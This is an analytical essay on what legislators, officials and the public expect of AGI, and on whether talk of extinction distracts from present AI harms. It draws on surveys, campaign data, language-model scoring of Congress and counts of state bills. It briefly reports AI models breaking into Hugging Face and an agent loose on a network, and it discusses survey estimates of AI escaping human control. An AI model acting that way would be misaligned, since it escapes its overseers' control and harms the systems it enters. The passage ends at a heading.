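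|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The 22.4% increase is based on Congress usually posting 6.66 messages about AI a week. That rate is hard to reconcile with the total of 1,477 messages over three years, which averages more than nine a week. With the higher average, the increase would be about 16%.

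A bigger difficulty is that a link within the same week does not show whether the public's messages or Congress's came first. Schiff argues that the public probably led, because the public posted only 2.4% more messages in weeks when Congress was busy posting about AI. But a same-week link is much the same in either direction, and the two p-values are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002). The percentages differ largely because Congress posted so little about AI that one or two more messages were a noticeable increase. When Schiff used only the public's messages from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

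His second method does use earlier weeks. It extends the equation above to include the public, Congress and the newspaper, with two weeks of past messages for each. The public's messages accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's messages, and the newspaper's accounted for 4% to 5%, while Congress had no comparable effect on the public. This is the study's best evidence that the public led, but it is modest, partly because such calculations usually have to assume which group moves first within a week, and the result can depend on that assumption.

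An event such as the launch of a striking product could produce the same pattern if enthusiasts posted about it sooner than congressional offices did. Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out such events and warns against reading the results as proof of causation.

The people posting under #AI were not typical Americans either. He notes that Twitter users were younger, more educated and more often male than the population, but defends the choice because such people are also more likely to contact politicians. Companies also use the hashtag to advertise AI products, which may help explain why about 19% of the messages concerned innovation and only 5% ethics.

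Schiff had expected the public to have the most influence on ethics, where people can speak from experience of being watched or misjudged by a machine. But the public's messages predicted Congress's only for AI in general and for innovation. The public may still have influenced Congress on ethics. The estimate for ethics, 13.1%, is uncertain, and the gap between it and the 20.2% for innovation could be due to chance. The keywords also missed some ethical messages, which would have made a real link harder to detect.

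The trends support him better. In three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's messages about AI to around half, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably got their interest in ethics mainly from somewhere else, such as researchers, campaigners or the press. In a Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) analysed opinion articles in leading newspapers since the early 2010s. Their preliminary finding is that academics steered the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. Opinion articles show who spoke, but not whether any politician acted on what they read.

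Schiff's data has no separate category for AGI. His keywords for ethics include "humanity", "fear", "threat" and "human control", so a warning that AI could destroy humanity would count as ethics, as would a complaint about biased hiring software. Researchers could reclassify the messages using a separate keyword list for AGI, but the data would still end in 2019.

### Messages about extinction

No one seems to have published a randomised experiment testing messages about AGI or extinction on legislators by December 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* report that extinction was the least mobilising theme in tests on the general public. Legislators may respond differently because they have advisers and party leaders and do a different job.

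The closest evidence comes from a British campaign by ControlAI, an organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence. In December 2024 it began contacting members of parliament to brief them on the risk of extinction and then ask them to sign a public statement. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% later signed. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords.

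Signing is a public act, so a signature shows more commitment than a click. But the signatures are much weaker evidence of cause, because there was no control group. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline, and some might have signed after a briefing on something else. News about AI also changed a great deal during those sixteen months. The assessment was written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, who openly state a potential conflict of interest.

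The statement's wording makes it hard to tell what the signatories believed. It attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national security. It ends with a request that the government keep its promise of binding regulation. A member who cared only about that promise, or about cyberattacks, could have signed in good conscience.

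In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, including some signatories, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. ControlAI had mostly briefed backbenchers, who can propose such powers but rarely get them passed without government support. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

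## What US officials and lawmakers say they expect

A confidential survey can measure what people believe more accurately than clicks, signatures and speeches can, because respondents don't have to defend their answers in public. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked 111 national security professionals when they expected AGI and how dangerous it might be (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). No one seems to have published a similar survey of Congress, but in January 2026 a blogger used language models to score every member's public statements about AI.

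### Who answered the survey

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and to people other respondents suggested, so the sample was not random. It offered $150 to everyone who finished the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online.

Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the president's executive office and 21% in the intelligence agencies. These shares overlap because many had worked in more than one of them. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The rest of the respondents were mostly academics and technical experts. The published results do not separate current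 officials from former ones, so it is unclear how many respondents still make decisions.

### The questions about AGI

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". "ASI-like" systems, its term for superintelligence, would significantly surpass people in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Someone who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050 thought AGI was as likely as not to exist by 2032, but saw a 10% chance that it still would not exist by 2050. The report explains this format but does not reprint the full questionnaire.

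| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Best guess for AGI (the 50% year) | Median 2032, with 80% of respondents naming 2035 or earlier |
| Year by which AGI is 90% likely | Median 2040 |
| Step from AGI to superintelligence | Median 2038, though 20 respondents said it would never happen |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median probability 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
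| AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more |
| Human extinction caused by AI within 50 years | Most put the chance below 1% |

Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, for example with the 90% year before the 50% year. The researchers kept these people's middle answers and dropped the other two, so the median of 2032 is more reliable than the spread around it. Judging by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks after the survey closed, 2032 looks cautious for mathematics and reasoning, though "all domains" is a much higher standard.

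The answers about control and catastrophe are hard to reconcile. The typical respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within a decade, yet most thought a catastrophe much less likely. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the first scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Respondents may have believed that such an AI would probably do limited harm. Or they may have had something smaller in mind, such as an agent loose on a computer network, which happened days after the survey closed. Readers cannot tell which without the full wording of the questions.

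Respondents expected AGI within six years but disagreed on policy. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this slightly skewed towards caution, but the three-point gap is only about three of the 111 respondents. Respondents worried most about what other people would do with AI. Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was among the top three threats for 72% of them, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to machines.

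Some respondents rejected the whole subject. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another wrote that the military can improve its AI without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. Several suspected that companies adjust the definitions to attract investment.

### The 61% figure

The survey's most quoted result compares respondents' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe with how much catastrophic risk they said society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. On the second question, 35% would accept a risk of less than 1%, 26% would accept 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

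Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. The first two groups make up the 61% who rated the risk at or above what they find acceptable. That is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. But the nine or so who chose the same range twice may still find the risk acceptable, since someone who estimated it at 2% and would tolerate 4% could give the same answer to both questions. Only about 25 people clearly put the risk above their limit.

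The claim became stronger as the institute repeated it. The executive summary limits it to "those who answered both questions", but the foreword refers to "a majority of respondents", and the opening of the press release refers to a majority of national security experts. One passage in the report states that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 45% of the 56 respondents thought so.

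The press release misreported the answer about control in the same way, turning a median probability of 33% into the statement that "33% expected that scenario to occur". At the launch, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, went further and described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). But at least half of them had put the probability at 33% or lower. A legislator who read only the press release would get a more frightening picture of official opinion than the answers support.

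### Selection and sponsorship

More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. People who find the subject important are more likely to be in such a network and to spend most of an hour answering questions about it. More than two-thirds of the invitees did not finish the survey, so its results cannot establish even the median view of the people invited.

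The respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI, and one complained that it "does not yet feel the AGI". If they are right, a random sample of officials would probably have given later dates. Inviting more people from the same networks reduces random error but not bias, although the foreword argues that the sample's size kept it from being "overly biased in either direction".

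The Future of Life Institute supported and partnered on the survey. Besides its 2023 letter asking for a pause, it published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its head of AI and national security called the survey a "wake up call" for policymakers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state that they alone are responsible for the analysis, and they published findings that do not help a campaign for a ban, including low estimates of extinction risk and attacks on the idea of AGI.

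A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in the choice of questions. The institute had already written in its October 2025 announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, that the world was moving towards AGI. Asking how much catastrophic risk is acceptable for the sake of AI leadership also presents leadership and safety as a trade-off, which some respondents might not have done unprompted.

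Even so, the survey is valuable. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote it, said at the launch event that the institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach. The survey also records what these people expected before that summer's incidents. The institute began collecting answers just after Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, and stopped just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A second round with the same respondents could show how much the incidents changed their expectations.

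### The same dates from AI safety leaders

In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety answered similar questions before attending a summit on existential risk. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, one year later than the officials' median, and 73% named 2035 or earlier. Their survey defined AGI differently, as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including manual jobs such as building and cutting hair. One respondent would have named a year one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work on computers.

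Agreement between the two groups confirms their forecast only if they arrived at it separately, and they probably did not. Officials who work on AI policy read what AI safety researchers and companies publish, meet them at conferences and sometimes move from one group to the other. If the officials took their dates from the researchers, the second survey mostly measures the researchers' opinion again. The two groups may instead agree because they have looked at the same evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They note that their dates are also close to those of professional forecasters, and they take the overlap to mean that the leap in AI's abilities is large enough for different groups to see.

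Both surveys also left out most of the people likely to disagree. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, and surveys of AI researchers in general have produced later dates. The two dates, 2032 and 2033, are also close partly by luck, since the surveys used different definitions, and a stricter or looser definition could have moved either date by several years.

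The groups disagreed much more about danger. The safety leaders' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, while most of the officials put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The safety leaders' question also covered disempowerment without extinction, and some of them thought extinction itself fairly unlikely. But a gap this large suggests that if the officials did learn about AGI from the safety community, they accepted its timelines more readily than its views on the danger.

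### Two language models read Congress

Only about 16 respondents to the national security survey had ever worked in or for Congress, including staff. The broadest evidence on lawmakers is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by a writer under the name zroe1 (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and compiled notes and quotations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much China dominated their view of AI. zroe1 compared the scores with a measure of how left-wing or right-wing each member is. The whole process costs about $300, far less than paying people to read the statements of more than 500 politicians.

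Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the analysis leaves them out. Among the rest, few seemed to take AGI seriously. The post names 21 who did: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Party made no obvious difference to whether a member took AGI seriously, but a count of the short descriptions in the post shows that members' fears differed by party.

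| Party | Members named | At least partly concerned about safety | Mainly or only concerned about losing to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Republicans | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With so few people, one or two different judgements would change the result, and some of the descriptions are tentative (the Republican Dan Crenshaw is described as "maybe" concerned about safety). But the wider scores show the same pattern. The members who worried most about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk about AI only in terms of China, though members of both parties mentioned China often.

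The post also says that three of the members most concerned about AI safety know the technology well. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's in machine learning in his seventies. It concludes that those who know the technology fear it. Three examples are not enough to show this without a count of the technically trained members who are not worried. Beyer may also have started his degree because he was already concerned.

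### Noisy scores and missing members

zroe1 acknowledges that language models score texts inconsistently. To steady the scores, the program averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o assigned to it. If GPT-4o assigned a 50% probability each to 30 and 90, the member received 60. A middling score can therefore reflect either a moderate view or a record that the model could not interpret. zroe1 checked some of the scores and many of the quotations by hand and found few errors, but reports no systematic comparison with human readers.

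The China scale measures how exclusive a member's concern about China is rather than how strong it is, and better models would not fix this. A member scores 0 for never mentioning China, 50 for citing it as one reason among several, and 100 for citing it as the only reason. A senator who gave fifty speeches on Chinese AI and one on jobs could therefore score lower than a colleague who spoke about AI once and mentioned only China.

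The members without quotes affect the estimate more. The 21 named members make up about 4% of Congress, but the share would be about 32% if all 151 members without quotes also privately took AGI seriously. That is unlikely, but the data do not rule it out. Some of the 151 have probably said something about AI that the search missed, perhaps on local radio or in a long committee transcript. The search finds prominent members' views more easily because they leave more traces online. By contrast, the post rates Jill Tokuda of Hawaii as taking both AGI and its dangers seriously, based on very few statements.

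The reading is also out of date, because it came eight months before dozens of members responded to the extinction warnings of September 2026, as Solender reported. Repeating it now would require the same models and instructions, since otherwise a change in the scores might come from the method.

### What politicians say, believe and do

In a reply to *What Washington Says About AGI*, a reader who had recently begun working in politics warned that the public statements of members of Congress are not the same as their beliefs. The reader added that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has flaws that can serve as an excuse.

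The records of several members support the warning. The post lists Nathaniel Moran as a Republican who takes both AGI and safety seriously. His call for government to get out of innovators' way would give a misleading impression of him on its own, and so would his kill-switch bill. The post describes Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, as unconcerned about safety and mostly worried about China. Two months later she introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would limit the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. The description may be right if "safety" means the risk of losing control of AI, since her bill addresses how people use it, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting the bill.

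Institutions can also act against the views of many of their people. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Nearly half of the survey's respondents with government experience had served in that department, yet only 2% of all respondents would strongly prioritise speed. Anyone predicting the strategy from the survey would have been wrong. The two don't contradict each other, because many of those respondents have left and officials carry out a president's policy whatever they would prefer.

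Opinion and action did match on nuclear weapons. In the survey, 96% agreed that only humans should decide to use them, and in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The survey cannot have influenced the senators, because the institute did not publish it until September. The case for the rule does not depend on AGI either, since a system far below human ability could also misread a radar signal.

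People's private beliefs can be stronger or weaker than what they say in public. The Institute for Security and Technology says that strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. The evidence for this support is weak, because it comes from only the 42 people who answered the section on cybersecurity. Of these, 93% wanted some kind of standard, but only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. It is still plausible that officials hold stronger views than they express, since a serving official who publicly contradicted the president's AI policy would risk her job.

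### Evidence from Britain and the rest of Europe

The nearest British equivalent is a YouGov poll from May 2023. It surveyed 108 members of parliament, chosen to reflect the make-up of the House of Commons, which makes the sample better than the American one. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The questions covered jobs, fairness, disinformation and the speed of change but, as far as the published summary shows, not AGI.

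Since then the British evidence has consisted of public statements. The politicians who back ControlAI's campaign include a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary. But ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers" (California Insider, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). He has an interest in showing that his campaign is still needed, but his meetings with many politicians also gave him a basis for judging.

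In a written answer to the House of Lords on 17 December 2025 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), the British minister Baroness Lloyd said that there was considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". The answer gives the government's agreed position, so it does not show what Lloyd or any other minister personally expects.

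Nine months later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill for the ban, which ControlAI had drafted. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from Out-Law News, explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law. A backbencher therefore risks little by supporting this one, and the signatures are weaker evidence of belief than a vote on a bill that might pass.

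There seems to be no survey of European Parliament members about AGI. In April 2023, twelve of the more than 700 members signed an opinion responding to the call for a pause, but nobody has published what the others expected.

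## Whether talk of future AI draws attention away from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about future AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, which researchers call the distraction argument. *Nature* made this argument in an editorial in June 2023, four weeks after the heads of three AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Some legislators have also adopted the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

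### The argument and two versions of it

The argument has three premises, and many critics of the industry add a fourth claim about motives.

1. Lawmakers, journalists and the public can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Talk of AGI takes up a substantial share of the attention they give to AI.
3. Without that talk, they would give more attention to discrimination, working conditions, privacy and the market power of large companies.
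4. AI companies gain from the shift, because rules on existing products would cost them money now.

Talk of future AI can draw attention away from present harms even if nobody, including companies, profits from it. This can happen even if AGI is a real danger, because a committee that spends time on it has less time for other subjects, although people who believe in the danger would not call that a distraction.

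The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who in its account dismissed the climate impact of data centres because people were not organised to solve climate change anyway and AGI had the best chance of doing so. The institute argues that such promises keep investors paying for computing power and give governments an excuse to "sit on their hands". It also objects that other people's expertise gets lost. Nurses know how AI affects patient care, and parents have campaigned against facial recognition in classrooms, but people debating AGI treat engineers as the main experts on both.

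AI Now similarly argues that warnings of extinction make flawed products look all-powerful, encourage people to use those products, and reduce the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He had made the case a year earlier in a paper that the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises. Mueller finds three fallacies behind the fear of extinction: that a machine can have general intelligence, that machines have human motives, and that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world and society.

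The two versions lead to different policies. AI Now thinks AGI talk protects companies from regulation, and it wants governments to curb their power. Mueller thinks the fear of AGI creates false urgency about "AI governance" in general, so he could oppose some of the new laws that AI Now would welcome. His version also depends more on AGI being impossible, whereas AI Now's point about priorities could still be right if AGI were a year away. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games make the claim that AGI is impossible harder to defend in 2026, and they also weaken AI Now's description of the models as shallow.

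### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on whether such talk distracts the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

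Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

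The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the p-values are adjusted because that many tests produce some apparent effects by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
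| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Most of their ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas distraction from those harms should have lowered the ratings. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

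The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. If it had been the only test, it would have been reported as evidence of distraction. The third study did not reproduce the drop, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Hoes and Gilardi's statement in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction is more careful than their title.

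The experiments also tested only the effect of reading five headlines once. Years of news about AGI might have a different effect, and AI Now's complaint is partly about promises of AGI, whereas the experiments tested warnings. In the tests reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, however, messages about job losses or damage to mental health raised more concern than messages about extinction. This suggests that warnings of extinction are unlikely to displace these other worries.

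### From public concern to committee time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set their agendas, spend money and choose experts. A person can be very concerned about both biased hiring software and rogue AI, but a committee with time for only one topic has to choose, and its chair may follow the advice of party leaders, staff or lobbyists instead of public opinion. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

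The number of witnesses at congressional hearings is the closest available measure of committee time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. By this measure, Congress's attention to AI grew about sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT came out, so discussion of future AI did not have to take time from discussion of present harms. The extra hours may have come from subjects unrelated to AI.

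Between 2017 and 2025, 49 witnesses in the House of Representatives spoke at hearings on national security and defence, 20 at hearings on users' risks and rights, and 18 at hearings on privacy and legal questions. Another 60 spoke at hearings on AI governance in general, where members could ask about anything. Stanford HAI's categories don't include one for AGI. The figures fit better with national security drawing attention away from present harms than with talk of extinction doing so.

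The witness figures give mixed support to AI Now's point about expertise. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, the industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while the share of academics fell from 26% to 15%. But the share from the group that includes charities and campaigners also grew, from 26% to 38%, and the share of government officials fell the most. Companies also build most of the leading models, so committees had a reason other than AGI to call them.

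### State bills, 2023 to 2026

If AGI talk drew legislators' attention away from present harms, the number of bills on those harms should have fallen or stayed flat as the talk spread. State legislatures provide the best test because they pass far more AI laws than Congress does. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts bills introduced, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and its 2026 edition count laws passed. The only total for bills in 2026 comes from Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), on a website with no named author. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted the laws passed in 2026 up to July.

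| Year | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | 49 |
| 2024 | 635 | 131 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 150 |
| 2026 | 2,028 by 13 April | 109 by 1 July |

The totals depend on definitions. MultiState includes bills on driverless cars and facial recognition, while Stanford counts only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence". The figure for 2026 may include bills carried over from 2025, which about half of the states that were in the second year of a session allow. Growth in the number of laws has slowed. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, had counted 121 by the same date in 2025. But Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so a small drop was likely.

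Most state AI bills in 2025 had little to do with AGI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts 210 of that year's bills that could affect private companies. Bills on automated or high-risk decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, accounted for 11.7%, employment for 9.6% and health care for 8.8%. Bills on frontier and foundation models, which prompt most talk of AGI, accounted for 2.9%, and a separate AI safety category for 5.4%. The laws that passed also dealt more often with existing problems than with frontier models. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 of that year's 144 new laws dealt with deepfakes, and two dealt with the safety of frontier models.

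Bill counts probably understate the attention that frontier models receive, because one contested bill can take up more of a legislature's time than many routine ones. Babwah Brennen writes that regulation of these models has been at the forefront of policy debates for several years, although only California and New York passed such laws in 2025 and Illinois was the only other state close to doing so by July 2026. But California and New York were also the two states that passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and legislators in 14 states followed them in 2026. Work on extreme risks evidently did not prevent them from acting on a present harm in 2025. Both states have large, well-staffed legislatures, though, and a part-time legislature might have had to choose between the two issues.

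### The decline of discrimination laws

Efforts to legislate against algorithmic discrimination, the present harm that the distraction argument usually puts first, have suffered setbacks. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring and housing. Legislators in other states introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, and all of them failed, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues. In 2026 Colorado cut back its own law. Babwah Brennen calls this a "near total collapse" of broad protection, although the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) notes that some new state laws still impose duties not to discriminate.

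AGI talk is a poor explanation for states' turn away from comprehensive AI laws. Babwah Brennen and colleagues partly blame the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Gluck and colleagues describe how industry and free-market groups argued that broad laws would stifle innovation and make America less competitive. States also turned away from comprehensive laws on privacy, cryptocurrency and children's safety online, and AGI talk is unlikely to have caused the shift on cryptocurrency. The AI bills that gained support also addressed present harms, involving chatbots, health insurers and algorithmic pricing.

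Talk of an AI race may have done more than talk of catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The order exempted laws on child safety and data centres, two subjects on which states were very active in 2026. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states chose to regulate, though he adds that both subjects would have attracted attention without it. He also found no clear link between how much federal money a state stood to lose and whether it passed an AI law. Dominance in AI is a broader aim than AGI, so even proof that the order shifted states' attention would support only a modified version of the argument that talk of AGI distracts from present harms.

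Rising totals do not refute the argument either, because legislators might have passed even more laws on present harms if nobody had mentioned AGI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the interest in generative AI and the worry about extinction. It could also have caused the increase in ordinary AI bills, masking a smaller decrease caused by distraction.

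Comparing states with more and less AGI talk would not easily solve the problem. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* and found the most activity in two overlapping groups: Democratic-leaning states with younger populations, and high-income states with Democratic governors. California belongs to both groups and is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its legislators probably hear more about AGI than those in most other states.

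The evidence does not cover market power, AI Now's main concern. Gluck and colleagues have no category for it. The 2026 counts also stop before GPT-6 Astra and the extinction warnings of September, so they miss the months when talk of AGI was loudest.

### Federal bills

Federal figures are less complete. MultiState counted 107 AI bills in Congress in 2024, and Stanford HAI counted 25 that became law between 2016 and 2025. The best-known recent law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, addresses a present harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours.

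Pending bills show a similar emphasis. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* classifies federal bills by purpose. Of the first dozen it listed in mid-2026, five were under the heading "Mitigating Harms" and dealt with children's use of chatbots, copyright or AI's effect on jobs. Most of the others would fund research or training, and none was mainly about AGI. These bills are not a representative sample, and introducing a bill takes little effort, but they show that members of Congress were still proposing rules on present harms after three years of warnings about extinction.

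### What companies gain

AI Now is right that companies benefit from promises of AGI, which help them raise money. It is less clear that they benefit from warnings of extinction. A warning can make a product seem powerful, but it can also lead to rules, which companies have often opposed. In 2023, Google and Microsoft lobbied against parts of the EU's rules for large models. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Companies that spent money fighting such rules seem unlikely to have used talk of extinction as a strategy for avoiding regulation.

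Companies can still profit from talk of future AI while opposing laws to regulate it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms, but finds that companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It adds that OpenAI's restrictive agreements with staff limited discussion of all kinds of harm, which does not suggest that the company wanted people to talk about extinction instead.

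Some companies have since changed their position. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up lobby group Engine, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill on frontier models, which requires outside audits from 2028, after opposing similar efforts. OpenAI said that a few large states could in effect set a national standard. A large company may well prefer one demanding standard to fifty different ones, so it may support a safety law out of self-interest, but this does not show that OpenAI wanted to avoid rules on present harms.

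### Replies from people who warn of catastrophe

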